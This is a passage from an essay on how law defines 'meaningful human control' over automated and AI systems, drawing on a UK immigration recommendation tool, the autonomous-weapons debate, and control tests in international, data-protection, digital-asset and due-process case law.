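# What makes human control over AI "meaningful" in law, and how each domain's legal principles set the test

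## Control as a fact and control as a legal test

Human control over a machine is meaningful when the control is good enough for the purpose for which law or ethics requires it. The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from 2013, in the debate over autonomous weapons, and people now apply it to many other machines. It does not specify how much control is enough. Anyone who drafts a requirement of meaningful human control, or judges whether someone has met it, first has to distinguish having control of something from passing a legal test of control, because ordinary speech does not separate the two.

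A tool in British immigration enforcement shows the difference. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches migrants' records and recommends the next action in a case. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training materials that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. The recommendations cover matters including deportation and bail conditions. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. To accept, the official "clicks one button marked 'accept'", according to a Guardian report that EIN, an immigration-law information service, quotes.

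The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that IPIC "provides recommendations only", that a member of staff accepts or rejects each one, and that there are no targets for either. Privacy International filed its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the ICO on 18 August 2025.

Suppose an official clicks "accept" on an AI system's recommendation to deport someone, and the department deports them. The official could have refused, but neither that fact nor the details of the click settle whether a court should treat the deportation as the official's decision. That depends on the purpose the court expects human involvement to serve.

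### Control as a fact

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 1984 that A controls B if and only if A can put B into any state A wants within B's "normal range". *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a training card that the British defence laboratory Dstl helped to produce, splits this definition into wanting a thing to be in a certain state and being able to bring that state about. The "normal range" condition means that a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly.

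Deane Baker's *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022) adds that control requires knowledge. A user who does not know about a device's unlabelled off switch lacks control of the device, even if another user who knows about the switch has control. Control also comes in degrees. Someone who can turn a machine left or right with an unmarked dial, but cannot tell how far, has "bare control".

The IPIC official passes Dennett's test easily if B is the file on the screen: the official wants the recommendation rejected, clicks, and the system records a rejection. But let B be something the official presumably cares about more, namely that the department deports only people whom it may lawfully deport. An official who cannot tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one has no way to steer towards that, even with two working buttons. The worry is not idle, since Privacy International reports that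 immigration records have carried wrong names, photographs or immigration status in thousands of cases. (The training materials show how the screen works. They are weaker evidence of how carefully officials read what is on it.)

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds this point into a more recent definition of control, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must be plausibly achievable and must not be "a foregone conclusion". Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. The paper defines a goal as a desired state of the world, so commanding a device is not enough, just as a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook stays hungry. It concludes that one must always ask who is in control and at what level. With IPIC, a minister might steer deportation policy quite effectively while the official at the screen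 controls very little.

Both definitions are factual, and one can test them, at least in principle, by seeing what happens when the person wants something else. A military definition, which Chin and colleagues include among those they collect from other fields, works differently. It defines control as the authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Law or rank confers this authority, and the commander still has it when the radio fails and orders cannot get through.

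### What a legal test adds

A legal test of control has legal consequences. Passing it can mean that a person must pay for damage (liability), that their official act stands (validity), or that they may lawfully switch the machine on (permission). Because of these consequences, people who agree on what happened can still disagree about the legal result.

The Federal Court of Australia divided in this way in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked the office to waive the interest. An official keyed details into a template for bulk letters, and the letter went out before he had read it. The tax office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015, which was roughly A$318,000 less than the debt. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed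 money and paid on that date. The tax office later maintained that it had not yet made any decision about the interest when it sent the letter, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest.

Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion that someone has reached by a mental process and an outward act that makes it final, and that the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He asked whether the official had acted within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision, and he answered yes to both. He added that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" as agencies automate. The High Court refused leave to appeal in October 2018 because the appeal had insufficient prospects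 of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

The judges were arguing about the word "decision" rather than "control", and the official had filled in a form rather than approved a recommendation, but the case shows the same gap between an act and its legal meaning. Requiring a human mind behind the official act cost the citizen the money, although such a requirement might be expected to protect him. Kerr's outward test would have protected his reliance on the letter. Neither test is truer to the facts than the other, because they serve different ends.

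### The parts of a test

A domain is an area of activity with its own body of law, such as armed conflict or road traffic. A legal principle is a general aim or value that a body of law protects and that guides how people interpret its rules. For example, the protection of civilians is a principle of the law of armed conflict.

A rule fixes in advance what lawmakers require. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives the example of the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines, which limited how long an unanchored mine may stay active. A standard states an aim and leaves its application to later judgment. The US Department of Defense set a standard in 2012 when it required weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate"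 is a qualifier, an adjective that sets how much or what kind of human involvement the drafter requires. Other qualifiers include "meaningful" and "effective".

Standards are vague, sometimes on purpose. In *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control*, Rebecca Crootof sees benefits in leaving "meaningful human control" imprecise while states look for consensus on a new technology. But she requires an interpretive floor, so that nobody may read the standard in a way that conflicts with the existing law on choosing and attacking targets.

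Applying a standard to a case requires criteria, meaning conditions that someone can check. One example is that the reviewer had the power to change the outcome, and the IPIC official meets that criterion.

The last issue is the object of control, or what the human is supposed to control. UNIDIR writes the phrase as "Meaningful Human Control over ______?" and offers three ways to fill the blank: weapon systems, their critical functions (such as selecting a target), or individual attacks. The choice matters just as much in an office. An IPIC official decides on individual recommendations, but business rules determine which records come up at all, and managers can narrow the results to suit operational priorities.

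*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that legal theorists use "norm", "rule" and "principle" in conflicting ways, and settles for treating rules as more concrete specifications of a general norm of human control.

### Control and oversight

Legislators often write "oversight" where others write "control", as in the EU's AI Act. Human oversight is supervision of a system by a person who can intervene, and it may or may not amount to control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found people confusing the two terms in both management and AI regulation, and proposed separating them by time and purpose. In their view, control operates before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight, which they understand more broadly than live supervision, mostly detects and corrects failures afterwards or works at the level of policy. They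 take from research on company boards the idea that control is a capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", whereas an overseer watches what others do.

Their most useful observation for a drafter is that oversight prevents harm only when someone also has control. An alarm that alerts a person to odd behaviour in a system doesn't prevent harm unless that person can then stop the system. An official who examines a recommendation before a deportation is at least in a position to exercise control. An auditor who samples last year's decisions is exercising oversight, but the person may already have been deported by then.

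Whether a person oversees a system or is part of its controls depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood imagine an automated factory line with a human inspector at the end. If the system is the line alone, the inspector oversees it. If the system includes the inspector, the inspector is one of its controls. They let management choose the boundary, provided that management documents the choice. In a legal requirement, the drafter should make this choice, because otherwise the operator will. Manheim and Homewood also warn of designers who include a person merely to tick a box. This is token involvement, a human step that is formally present but cannot or does not affect the outcome.

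### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a reply to the British government. On 26 March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note the Ministry of Defence had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as only a small technical step, and thought it would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of armed conflict.

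Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law and policy of weapons, published *Killer Robots* in April 2013. The paper's central point was that a human always sets some parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, so a pledge of "human control" alone excludes very little. The organisation asked the government to commit instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful" because, on Article 36's account, control stops being meaningful once a single system carries out several attacks that each call for timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects.

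The paper also contained a first list of requirements. Those who plan an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the weapon's effects. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible have to answer for the outcome. The positive action requirement is already close to a criterion, since one can check whether somebody acted, but "adequate" information remains a standard.

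Others, including a group of experts in Berlin in 2010, had already spoken of human control over weapons, but UNIDIR credits Article 36 with the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2016 Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, set out the two premises behind it. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to diplomats, provides some evidence for this claim about opinion, citing a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55% opposed autonomous weapons. The second premise is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in a substantive sense. The 2013 memo had already described a person who presses the button every time a light comes on and knows nothing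 else.

A person who merely presses the button has control in the most minimal factual sense, because no shot would be fired otherwise. An official who clicks "accept" on every recommendation without reading it is in the same position. Moyes's premises rule out both a machine acting alone and a person who merely presses the button, and he left what else is required to discussion and negotiation.

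The phrase spread from weapons to automated vehicles and medicine. *Meaningful human control* (2021) recounts how researchers built frameworks to analyse and measure such control in automated vehicles. More recently, *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) has applied the phrase to authorship with generative AI, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) has applied it to AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf.

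The phrase "meaningful human control" still lacks a universally accepted definition, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). Even within the weapons debate, some treat it as a moral imperative, some as an operational test and some as a means of complying with existing law, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* A drafter who wants to use the phrase must therefore decide what "meaningful" adds to the control that a person already has in fact, and where to draw its meaning from.

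## How principles shaped the definition of control in earlier cases

"Control" had several legal meanings long before the term "meaningful control" came into use. Judges have had to decide whether a government controlled a foreign army and whether a search engine company controls the personal data it finds. Commercial lawyers have had to define control of a bitcoin, and traffic law has its own test, "actual physical control" of a car. Those who wrote these tests usually considered what would follow from a finding of control. Their reasons show drafters where a threshold can come from when the facts alone do not determine one.

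### Armies and the states behind them

In the early 1980s the United States paid, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua sued the United States over this help and also sought to hold it responsible for the contras' own violations of the law of war. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice refused to treat those violations as American acts. It held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American part in financing the contras, choosing their targets and planning their whole operation would not be enough. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations took place.

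A state that pays an army and picks its targets has a good deal of control over it in Dennett's factual sense. The judges looked more narrowly at whether the state controlled the operation in which somebody broke the law. They observed that the contras could well have committed such acts without American control, and they held the United States responsible only for its own conduct. By funding, training and arming the contras, it had clearly breached the principle that states must not intervene in each other's affairs.

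Thirteen years later, another international court loosened the test. Duško Tadić was on trial for crimes against non-Serb civilians in the Prijedor area of Bosnia. After the 1992 takeover, the new authorities held such civilians in several prison facilities, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*. Some of the charges were for "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, war crimes that the tribunal could punish only if the conflict was international. The judges therefore had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting for itself or on behalf of the neighboring Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro).

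The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (1999), found no criteria in the law of war for deciding when a state controls an armed group, so it turned to the law of state responsibility. It declined to apply the Nicaragua test to organised armed groups. It held that a state has "overall control" of such a group if it finances and equips the group and also helps to coordinate or plan its military activity. The state need not choose targets or order any particular act. The tribunal kept a strict test for lone individuals and unorganised crowds. If a private individual kidnaps an official, for example, the kidnapping is the state's act only if the state gave specific instructions for it or publicly approved it afterwards.

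The judges explained the difference by how organised groups work. A soldier in a unit with a chain of command normally conforms to the group and obeys its head, so whoever controls the head has a great deal of control over the members. A person acting alone has no such structure. The judges openly based this reasoning on the principle that a state must not act through other people and then disown them when they break the law.

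Yugoslavia kept paying Bosnian Serb officers after its own army officially withdrew in May 1992, and continued to direct and supervise operations. The judges concluded that the two armies were not separate "in any genuine sense". They therefore found that the conflict was international and convicted Tadić of grave breaches.

In 1993, Bosnia sued Yugoslavia, later Serbia, at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention. The case came to centre on Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed the adult men of the Muslim community in July 1995. In its 2007 judgment, the Court returned to the effective control test. Bosnia had to show that Serbia had given instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which violations occurred. The Court rejected the looser overall control test because a state is responsible only for its own conduct, including the conduct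 of people who act on its behalf. It said this test "stretches too far, almost to breaking point" the link between what a state's organs do and what the state must answer for.

The Court thought the overall control test might well be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but said that logic does not require the same test for deciding whether a state is responsible for particular acts. The ICTY had said that logic does require the same test, because in both cases the judges are asking whether someone acted for a state.

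The Court's position seems stronger because the two findings have different consequences. Classification settles which rules apply to the fighting and to the people caught up in it. Because it covers the whole war, the natural evidence for it is the state's part in planning and supplying that war. If lawyers had to prove foreign orders for each operation, the same war might change from international to internal from one day to the next, and a prisoner could hardly know which rules protected him. Attribution treats a particular massacre as the state's own act, and a government can run another army's campaign for years without having ordered a given killing.

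In its 2007 judgment, the Court distinguished several kinds of link between a state and a group of killers, each with its own legal result.

| Link between the state and the perpetrators | What the state answers for |
|---|---|
| Complete dependence on the state | All their acts in that capacity, as if they were a state organ |
| State instructions, or effective control of the operation | The wrongful acts in that operation |
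| Aid from the state in the knowledge that genocide was under way or imminent | Complicity |
| Capacity to influence them, when the state knew or should have known of a serious risk | Its own failure to do what it could to prevent genocide |

Bosnia did not prove any of the first three but succeeded on the last, where geographical distance and political ties help to show how much a state could have done. A state with strong influence over a group may be unable to guarantee that a massacre will not happen, but the duty is only to use the means reasonably available. Serbia's inaction was therefore unlawful, even though its influence was too weak to make the genocide its own act. The difference between committing genocide and failing to prevent it also affected the remedy, since the Court awarded Bosnia no compensation.

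The *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007) argued that the Court had chosen the wrong test for the case, because overall control is more appropriate than effective control when a state and an armed group share the objective of committing international crimes. This is a sensible point, since partners who want the same crime have less need for orders. Cassese, who had sat on the Tadić appeal, later responded to the Court's reasons for rejecting overall control. The dispute continues, and Rowe (2025) urges the Court to adopt overall control in armed conflicts because effective control makes it hard to hold states to account for the groups they support. These critics give priority to accountability, while the majority gave priority to limiting a state's responsibility to its own conduct, but both assume that the required degree of control should depend on a principle.

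### The "controller" of personal data

In data protection, a court with a different aim moved the threshold for control the other way. EU law places most duties on the "controller", meaning whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. The word suggests someone with close control over the data, and Google relied on that reading.

*Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (Margoni, 2014) describes a complaint that a Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, made to the national data protection agency in 2010. A Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of property to recover his social security debts. Google replied that it was not the controller because it did not know which of the data on other people's pages were personal and had no control over those pages.

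The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in 2014. It accepted that Google did not control the newspaper's pages, but held that excluding a search engine operator for that reason would defeat the purpose of the broad definition, which is the "effective and complete protection" of the people whose data others process. Searching for a person's name can give anyone a more or less detailed profile of them, so a search engine affects privacy in a way that no single publisher does. A person can therefore, in some cases, have Google remove links from the results for their name even when the page itself is lawful and stays online.

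The Court paired its broad definition with a limit. A search engine operator must meet the requirements of data protection law "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google can remove a link from its results but cannot correct a newspaper's archive, so its duty covers the link. By contrast, the International Court of Justice made control the condition for a state's responsibility, and a state that met it answered for the whole wrongful act. In *Google Spain* the condition is easy to meet, and the operator's actual power then determines how much it has to do.

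In 2018, the EU court applied the same principle to a much smaller party, the Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company that ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices, and IRIS Merlin reports that neither Facebook nor the company told users about the cookies or what happened to their data afterwards. The company had not written the cookies and received only anonymous statistics. The court nevertheless repeated that "controller" must be read broadly to ensure effective and complete protection, and held that the company was a controller jointly with Facebook. The company had taken part in determining the purposes and means of the processing by opening the page and setting criteria for its audience. The court added that joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility.

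Under a test like the one in Nicaragua, the company would have escaped responsibility, because it did not direct any of the data collection. But a definition this broad can name companies that are unable to carry out a controller's duties. A company that never sees the cookie data cannot give a visitor a copy of it, even if the law clearly names it as a controller. *Responsibility for data protection*, an article on both rulings, finds that the court expanded the concept each time in the name of that principle, and notes doubts about whether a framework with roots in the 1960s works well with today's technology.

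In December 2025 the EU court went further in *Russmedia*, a case from Romania. An anonymous user of an online marketplace had posted a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the marketplace's operator was a controller of the data in the advertisement, although a user had written and posted it. The operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser was the person the data described. This is a heavier duty than Google's, which required it to act only after González asked. In ordinary speech, "controller" would describe the advertiser better than the operator.

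### Control in place of possession

Lawyers needed control to serve the same purpose for digital assets as possession does for physical objects such as coins and paintings. Someone who possesses a painting can enjoy it, keep others away from it and hand it over to a buyer. Nobody can physically possess a bitcoin. Its holder instead has a private key, a secret number that lets them instruct the network to move it.

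In England, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, treated control as a question of fact. A&O Shearman's *Law Commission final report on digital assets* gives the Commission's 2023 definition as the ability to exclude or permit access to a thing and to put it to the uses of which it is capable. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 then confirmed that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither traditional category, things in possession or things in action (such as debts). The Act sets no test of control. A panel of lawyers and technical experts issued guidance on control in March 2026, which DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) describes as a reference guide for judges and practitioners rather than a legal opinion.

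Other drafters wrote the test into the rules. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works to harmonise private law, adopted its Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law in 2023. Its draft listed three abilities a person needs to have control of a digital asset: to obtain substantially all the benefit of the asset, to prevent others from doing so, and to transfer control to someone else (UNIDROIT, 2022). The last two must be exclusive to that person. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states enact one by one, contains a closely related definition of control.

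The *benefit* element protects the holder's interest in using the asset. Article 12, as enacted in the Washington State Legislature's *Control of controllable electronic record*, requires the person to have power to "avail itself of substantially all the benefit" of the record. For a bitcoin, that means the power to spend or exchange it. Someone who can only look up the balance gets almost none of the benefit and so has no control.

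The exclusion requirement protects the holder, but it matters at least as much to people who might buy the asset or lend against it, because a coin that strangers could also spend would be worth little as payment or security. It also limits what can be controlled. McCann FitzGerald's *International draft principles to facilitate transactions in digital assets* points out that no individual controls a public blockchain, because the shared ledger runs on consensus among its users. The Principles therefore do not cover the ledger, but they do cover bitcoin that a user can move with a private key.

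The power to transfer mainly protects the next holder. A lender wants to know it can sell the asset if the borrower does not repay, and a buyer wants to be sure the seller cannot sell the same coin again. A transfer must therefore end the seller's power to use the record, as IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025) explains. Handing over a copy of a file would not be enough, because the seller would still have the original.

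Article 12 also requires that the person can readily identify itself as having these powers. This requirement serves outsiders, such as a rival lender or a court that has to rank competing claims. Under Iowa's version, the person can use a name, an identifying number, a cryptographic key, an office or an account number, so a holder can prove control without giving a name.

The drafters defined "exclusive" so that a power qualifies even if the person shares it with someone else, or if the system's own protocol can change or transfer the asset. The Florida Bar Business Law Section (2022) gives "multi-sig" arrangements, which require several signatures, as an example. A company may set up its wallet so that any payment needs two keys out of three, which protects it if a thief steals one key or an employee loses one. A literal reading of "exclusive" would leave out some of the most careful holders,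 because no single keyholder in such an arrangement has sole power. The exclusivity requirement is meant to keep out people the holder has not authorized, and the broader definition still does this because the holder has authorized the co-signers.

The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, limits this relaxation of the exclusivity requirement. Suppose Anna can move a coin only if Ben also signs, while Ben can move it alone. Anna's power is not exclusive, because she cannot stop Ben from taking the coin. If both had to sign, she could at least stop him. The drafters stopped treating a shared power as exclusive at the point where it no longer protects the holder against others.

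Once a person has the powers to exclude others and to transfer the asset, the law presumes that those powers are exclusive (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2024). Without this presumption, the holder would have to prove that nobody else has a copy of the key, which is almost impossible. A person can also have control through someone else who holds the asset on their behalf and acknowledges doing so. An investor who keeps bitcoin with a custodian can therefore have legal control without ever having seen the key.

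Slides from the Maine Legislature describe control under Article 12 as "digital possession" and explain that good-faith purchasers can take the asset free of competing property claims. That can include the claim of an owner whose key was stolen. The drafters put secure trade ahead of the return of stolen property, as the law has long done for banknotes. In England, by contrast, the expert panel's guidance on how people control digital assets in practice is meant to help identify their legal or equitable owners, according to LawtechUK's *Report on Control of Digital Assets*. For that purpose, control is evidence of who owns the asset, and a thief's control counts for much less.

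### A court that declined to extend control

Six young Portuguese applicants asked the European Court of Human Rights to extend the meaning of "control" further than it had before, in a case against Portugal and 32 other states. According to the Court's *Press country profile*, they complained that climate change was already bringing extreme heat to Portugal and that the heat was a major driver of wildfires.

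The European Convention on Human Rights obliges each state to secure rights to everyone within its "jurisdiction", which usually means on its territory. The exceptions are based on control. The summary of *Al-Skeini and Others v The United Kingdom*, a 2011 judgment, lists the authority and control of state agents, and effective control over an area. In an earlier case about northern Cyprus, the court had held Turkey responsible for the local authorities' actions because so many Turkish troops were there. It did not need to find that Turkey controlled the authorities' policies in detail.

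None of this helped the applicants in Portugal against a state such as Germany, whose agents had not detained them and whose troops did not occupy their towns. They therefore proposed control over their *interests*, meaning what Convention rights protect, such as life and health. States whose emissions heat the planet have some control over those interests wherever the people live.

In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the court rejected the new test. According to Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024), it reasoned that the capacity to affect rights abroad is not enough to establish jurisdiction, that the Convention is not designed to protect the environment in general, and that its protection rests on territoriality and subsidiarity (the principle that national authorities come first). The judges also worried that, because emissions anywhere affect people everywhere, states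 would owe Convention duties to people almost anywhere in the world, with no way of foreseeing to whom.

The claims against the 32 other states were therefore inadmissible. Portugal had jurisdiction, since the applicants lived there, but the claim against it also failed because they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

An article on Verfassungsblog calls the result odd. A state may effectively control the source of the harm, and the harmful conduct may be attributable to it under general international law, yet a victim abroad has no claim under the Convention because the state does not control the *victim*. This description is fair, and it shows that the court chose to look for control over the person harmed. In the court's view, jurisdiction concerns which people a state has undertaken to protect, and control over factories and power stations is little evidence of that.

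The applicants' argument was also weak on the facts of control. No single state could have set the temperature in Portugal to whatever it wanted, so none of them controlled it by Dennett's definition. But stronger facts might not have won the applicants the case. The International Court of Justice had held against Serbia a mere capacity to influence events, because the duty to prevent genocide requires a state to use whatever influence it has. The Strasbourg judges were applying a different treaty and were worried about how far it reached.

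### Reasons or rationalisations?

The American legal realists of the early twentieth century held that judges often decide who should win and find the reasons afterwards. On this sceptical view, courts choose a test of control to reach a result rather than to serve a principle, and they cite the principle to make the result look respectable.

The cases give the sceptic some support, because such general principles rarely decide a case on their own. The ICTY existed to try people for war crimes, and its looser test allowed it to convict Tadić of more of them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its test is easier on states. Both courts claimed support from the law of state responsibility, and both relied on principles with a real basis in it. The ICTY's was that states must not escape responsibility by acting through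 proxies, and the ICJ's was that states are responsible only for their own conduct. Similarly, the argument for "effective protection" succeeded against Google, but it was equally available to the young applicants from Portugal, who did not win their case.

Once a court has stated a principle, it constrains the court in later cases, including some where the court is probably tempted to set it aside. Bosnia argued before the International Court of Justice that genocide is special because it consists of many separate acts spread over time and space, and that the judges should therefore look for Serbian control over the whole campaign. Few facts could support an exception more strongly than those of Srebrenica. The Court nevertheless answered that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act unless a special rule clearly says so, and it decided the point on its "settled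 jurisprudence". Similarly, the EU court applied its phrase about effective and complete protection to the German education company's fan page, although the company was a far less obvious target than Google.

This is stronger evidence that judges are consistent than that they are sincere. A court may repeat an old test out of habit, and one court's reasons do not bind another, as the ICTY showed when it rejected the Nicaragua test. But the reply holds even if judges are insincere, because once they publish a reason, lawyers will cite it in the next case, and judges who want to depart from it have to publicly explain why.

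The objection is weaker against legislation. Article 12 defined control before any dispute arose under it, so its drafters had no verdict to justify. They may well have listened to banks and investors, but in that case their purpose was secure lending, and the elements of the test follow fairly closely from that purpose.

The disagreement between the two international courts also shows drafters what can happen when a rule doesn't state the aim of its control test. The 2007 judgment rests on Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which covers people who act under a state's "direction or control". The article doesn't say how much control is required or what aim should decide the amount. Each court supplied its own aim, and twenty years after the Srebrenica judgment lawyers are still arguing about which was right.

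## What the word "meaningful" adds to "control"

The rule on state responsibility that divided the two international courts has no adjective before "control". The adjective in "meaningful human control" is unusual because no one can judge whether control is meaningful without knowing what it is for, whereas anyone can tell whether a crane is under remote control by looking at where the operator stands. An official who sees only the names on a set of files has enough control to put them in alphabetical order, but far too little to decide who should leave the country.

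"Meaningful" is an evaluative word, like "fair" in "fair trial". Someone who says that a person's control over a machine is not meaningful is criticising the arrangement, and anyone who accepts the criticism accepts that somebody ought to change it.

### Article 36's reasons for the word

Article 36 answered complaints that "meaningful" was vague in a background paper for the 2016 weapons talks in Geneva. It still preferred the word, and said that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until states agreed on the form of control they wanted.

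One reason for choosing "meaningful" was that it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context. If control must be "appropriate", whoever judges the context also decides how much control is required, and may require almost none. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the later diplomatic phrase "context-appropriate" control both allow this. But "meaningful" control also depends partly on context. Article 36's own paper accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land, so the same weapon may need tighter limits on land. The main difference is that "meaningful" suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, to which context may add.

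The paper also objects that "effective" and "sufficient" are driven by outcomes, while "meaningful" comes from an overarching principle. If a weapon hit lawful targets 99 times in 100, its owner might call the control over it effective even if no person had looked at a single target. A good record would not make anybody's control meaningful. (Lawyers do not always use "effective" in this way, however. In the Nicaragua case, it described control over a particular operation, whatever the operation's success.)

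Article 36's last reason for using "meaningful" is that the word implies human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. An inspector could not test for that, but it helps explain why a signed form or a complete log is not enough to show that control was meaningful.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes give the adjective even less weight. They often write only "human control" because they take "meaningful" mainly as a sign that people still have to define the concept together. They expect the decision about where to draw the line to be political, not purely technical.

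Both papers add to the requirements that Article 36 listed in 2013. The technology should also be predictable, reliable and transparent, and people should be able to intervene in time. Article 36 admits that each element has its own threshold, but the list is an improvement on the word "meaningful" alone because evidence bears more directly on these narrower questions. An investigator can find out what an operator knew about an area before an attack, even if people then disagree about whether the operator knew enough.

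### Hearings, courts and contracts

American judges had been using "meaningful" in this way for almost fifty years before Article 36 did. In 1959, a Texas court divorced R. Wright Armstrong and his wife and gave her custody of their daughter. The mother then married Salvatore Manzo, who later applied to adopt the girl. Texas law required the father's consent unless he had failed for two years to support the child as far as he could afford. The mother swore that he had failed to do so, a judge consented in his place, and a court granted the adoption a few weeks later. Nobody had told Armstrong about the proceedings, although the Manzos knew exactly where he was.

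Armstrong then got a hearing and brought witnesses to show that he had supported his daughter, but the judge confirmed the adoption. The Texas appeal court thought this hearing had cured the lack of notice. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Armstrong v. Manzo* (1965), because Armstrong had to overturn an existing decree at the late hearing. The Manzos would have had to prove their case at a timely one, and they would have lost if neither side had offered any evidence.

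The Court held that a person must have the opportunity to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". According to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, the right to a hearing exists partly to ensure fair play in the abstract, but more particularly to protect people from arbitrary loss of what they have. A hearing after the loss, with the burden of proof reversed, protects them much less. Armstrong formally received a hearing, but it came too late to serve its purpose.

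Five years later, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court spelled out what the phrase requires for people on welfare. The case concerned New York residents whose payments the authorities wanted to stop. Quoting *Armstrong*, the Court said that recipients must receive timely notice with detailed reasons, and must be able to confront hostile witnesses and argue orally before whoever decides.

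The judges also used the hearing's purpose to decide what it could leave out. They held that the only function of a hearing before the payments stop is to protect the recipient from a mistaken termination. Because a full review would follow, the first hearing did not need a complete record or a comprehensive opinion.

*Bounds v. Smith* (1977) was about prisoners who wanted to challenge their convictions or their treatment. North Carolina had one prison law library for 13,000 inmates in 77 prison units, and a lower court called it "severely inadequate". The state did not stop anyone from writing to a court, and it argued that it had no further duty as long as it let inmates help each other.

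The US Supreme Court held that prisoners' access to the courts had to be "meaningful", meaning that they must have a reasonably adequate opportunity to present their claims. The majority reasoned that a lawyer who filed a case without researching the law would be close to incompetent, and that a prisoner without a lawyer needs the research at least as much. An inmate without law books also could not answer a page of citations from the state. Prisons therefore had to provide an adequate law library or help from people with legal training. The Court did not require any particular element and said that judges should assess each prison's plan as a whole.

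In dissent, Justice Rehnquist complained that earlier cases had protected a prisoner's physical access to a court, and that the majority had expanded this into "meaningful" access and then into a duty to buy libraries. He was right that the word changed the kind of duty. Not obstructing someone costs little, but making their access meaningful may require staff and money. The duty changes in the same way when a legislator goes from letting an official reject a machine's recommendation to requiring that the official can do so meaningfully.

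Justice Stewart doubted that libraries would help. He expected untrained inmates to file papers with the "veneer" of professional competence and none of its substance. In his view, a library could itself become an empty formality. Stewart applied the majority's own test but disagreed about the facts, and evidence can narrow that kind of disagreement.

In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), the Court narrowed the right by requiring a prisoner to show that a library's defects had actually hindered a legal claim. According to the University of Tennessee's County Technical Assistance Service, which advises county governments, the right covers only criminal appeals, habeas corpus applications (challenges to detention) and civil rights claims about prison conditions. The Court kept the word "meaningful" but changed the threshold by taking a narrower view of what access was for. The new requirement can be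 hard to meet, because a prisoner without law books may not know which argument he has missed.

*The Library Is Closed* (Linden, 2024) describes the case of Michael Rivera, a Pennsylvania prisoner who sued three guards for beating him. Before the trial, he asked for access to the prison's law library and received it the same day. The library had no books, only two computers, and neither worked during his trial. Officials refused to let him borrow material from elsewhere. Rivera represented himself, and the judge excluded his medical records because he had not introduced them properly. The jury found for the guards.

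Rivera had access to a library in the sense that he was allowed into the room, but its two computers didn't work. Linden would define meaningful access as access to the materials a lawyer would need to do the minimum preparation for competent representation. The threshold therefore depends on the task, and Rivera's access clearly fell below it.

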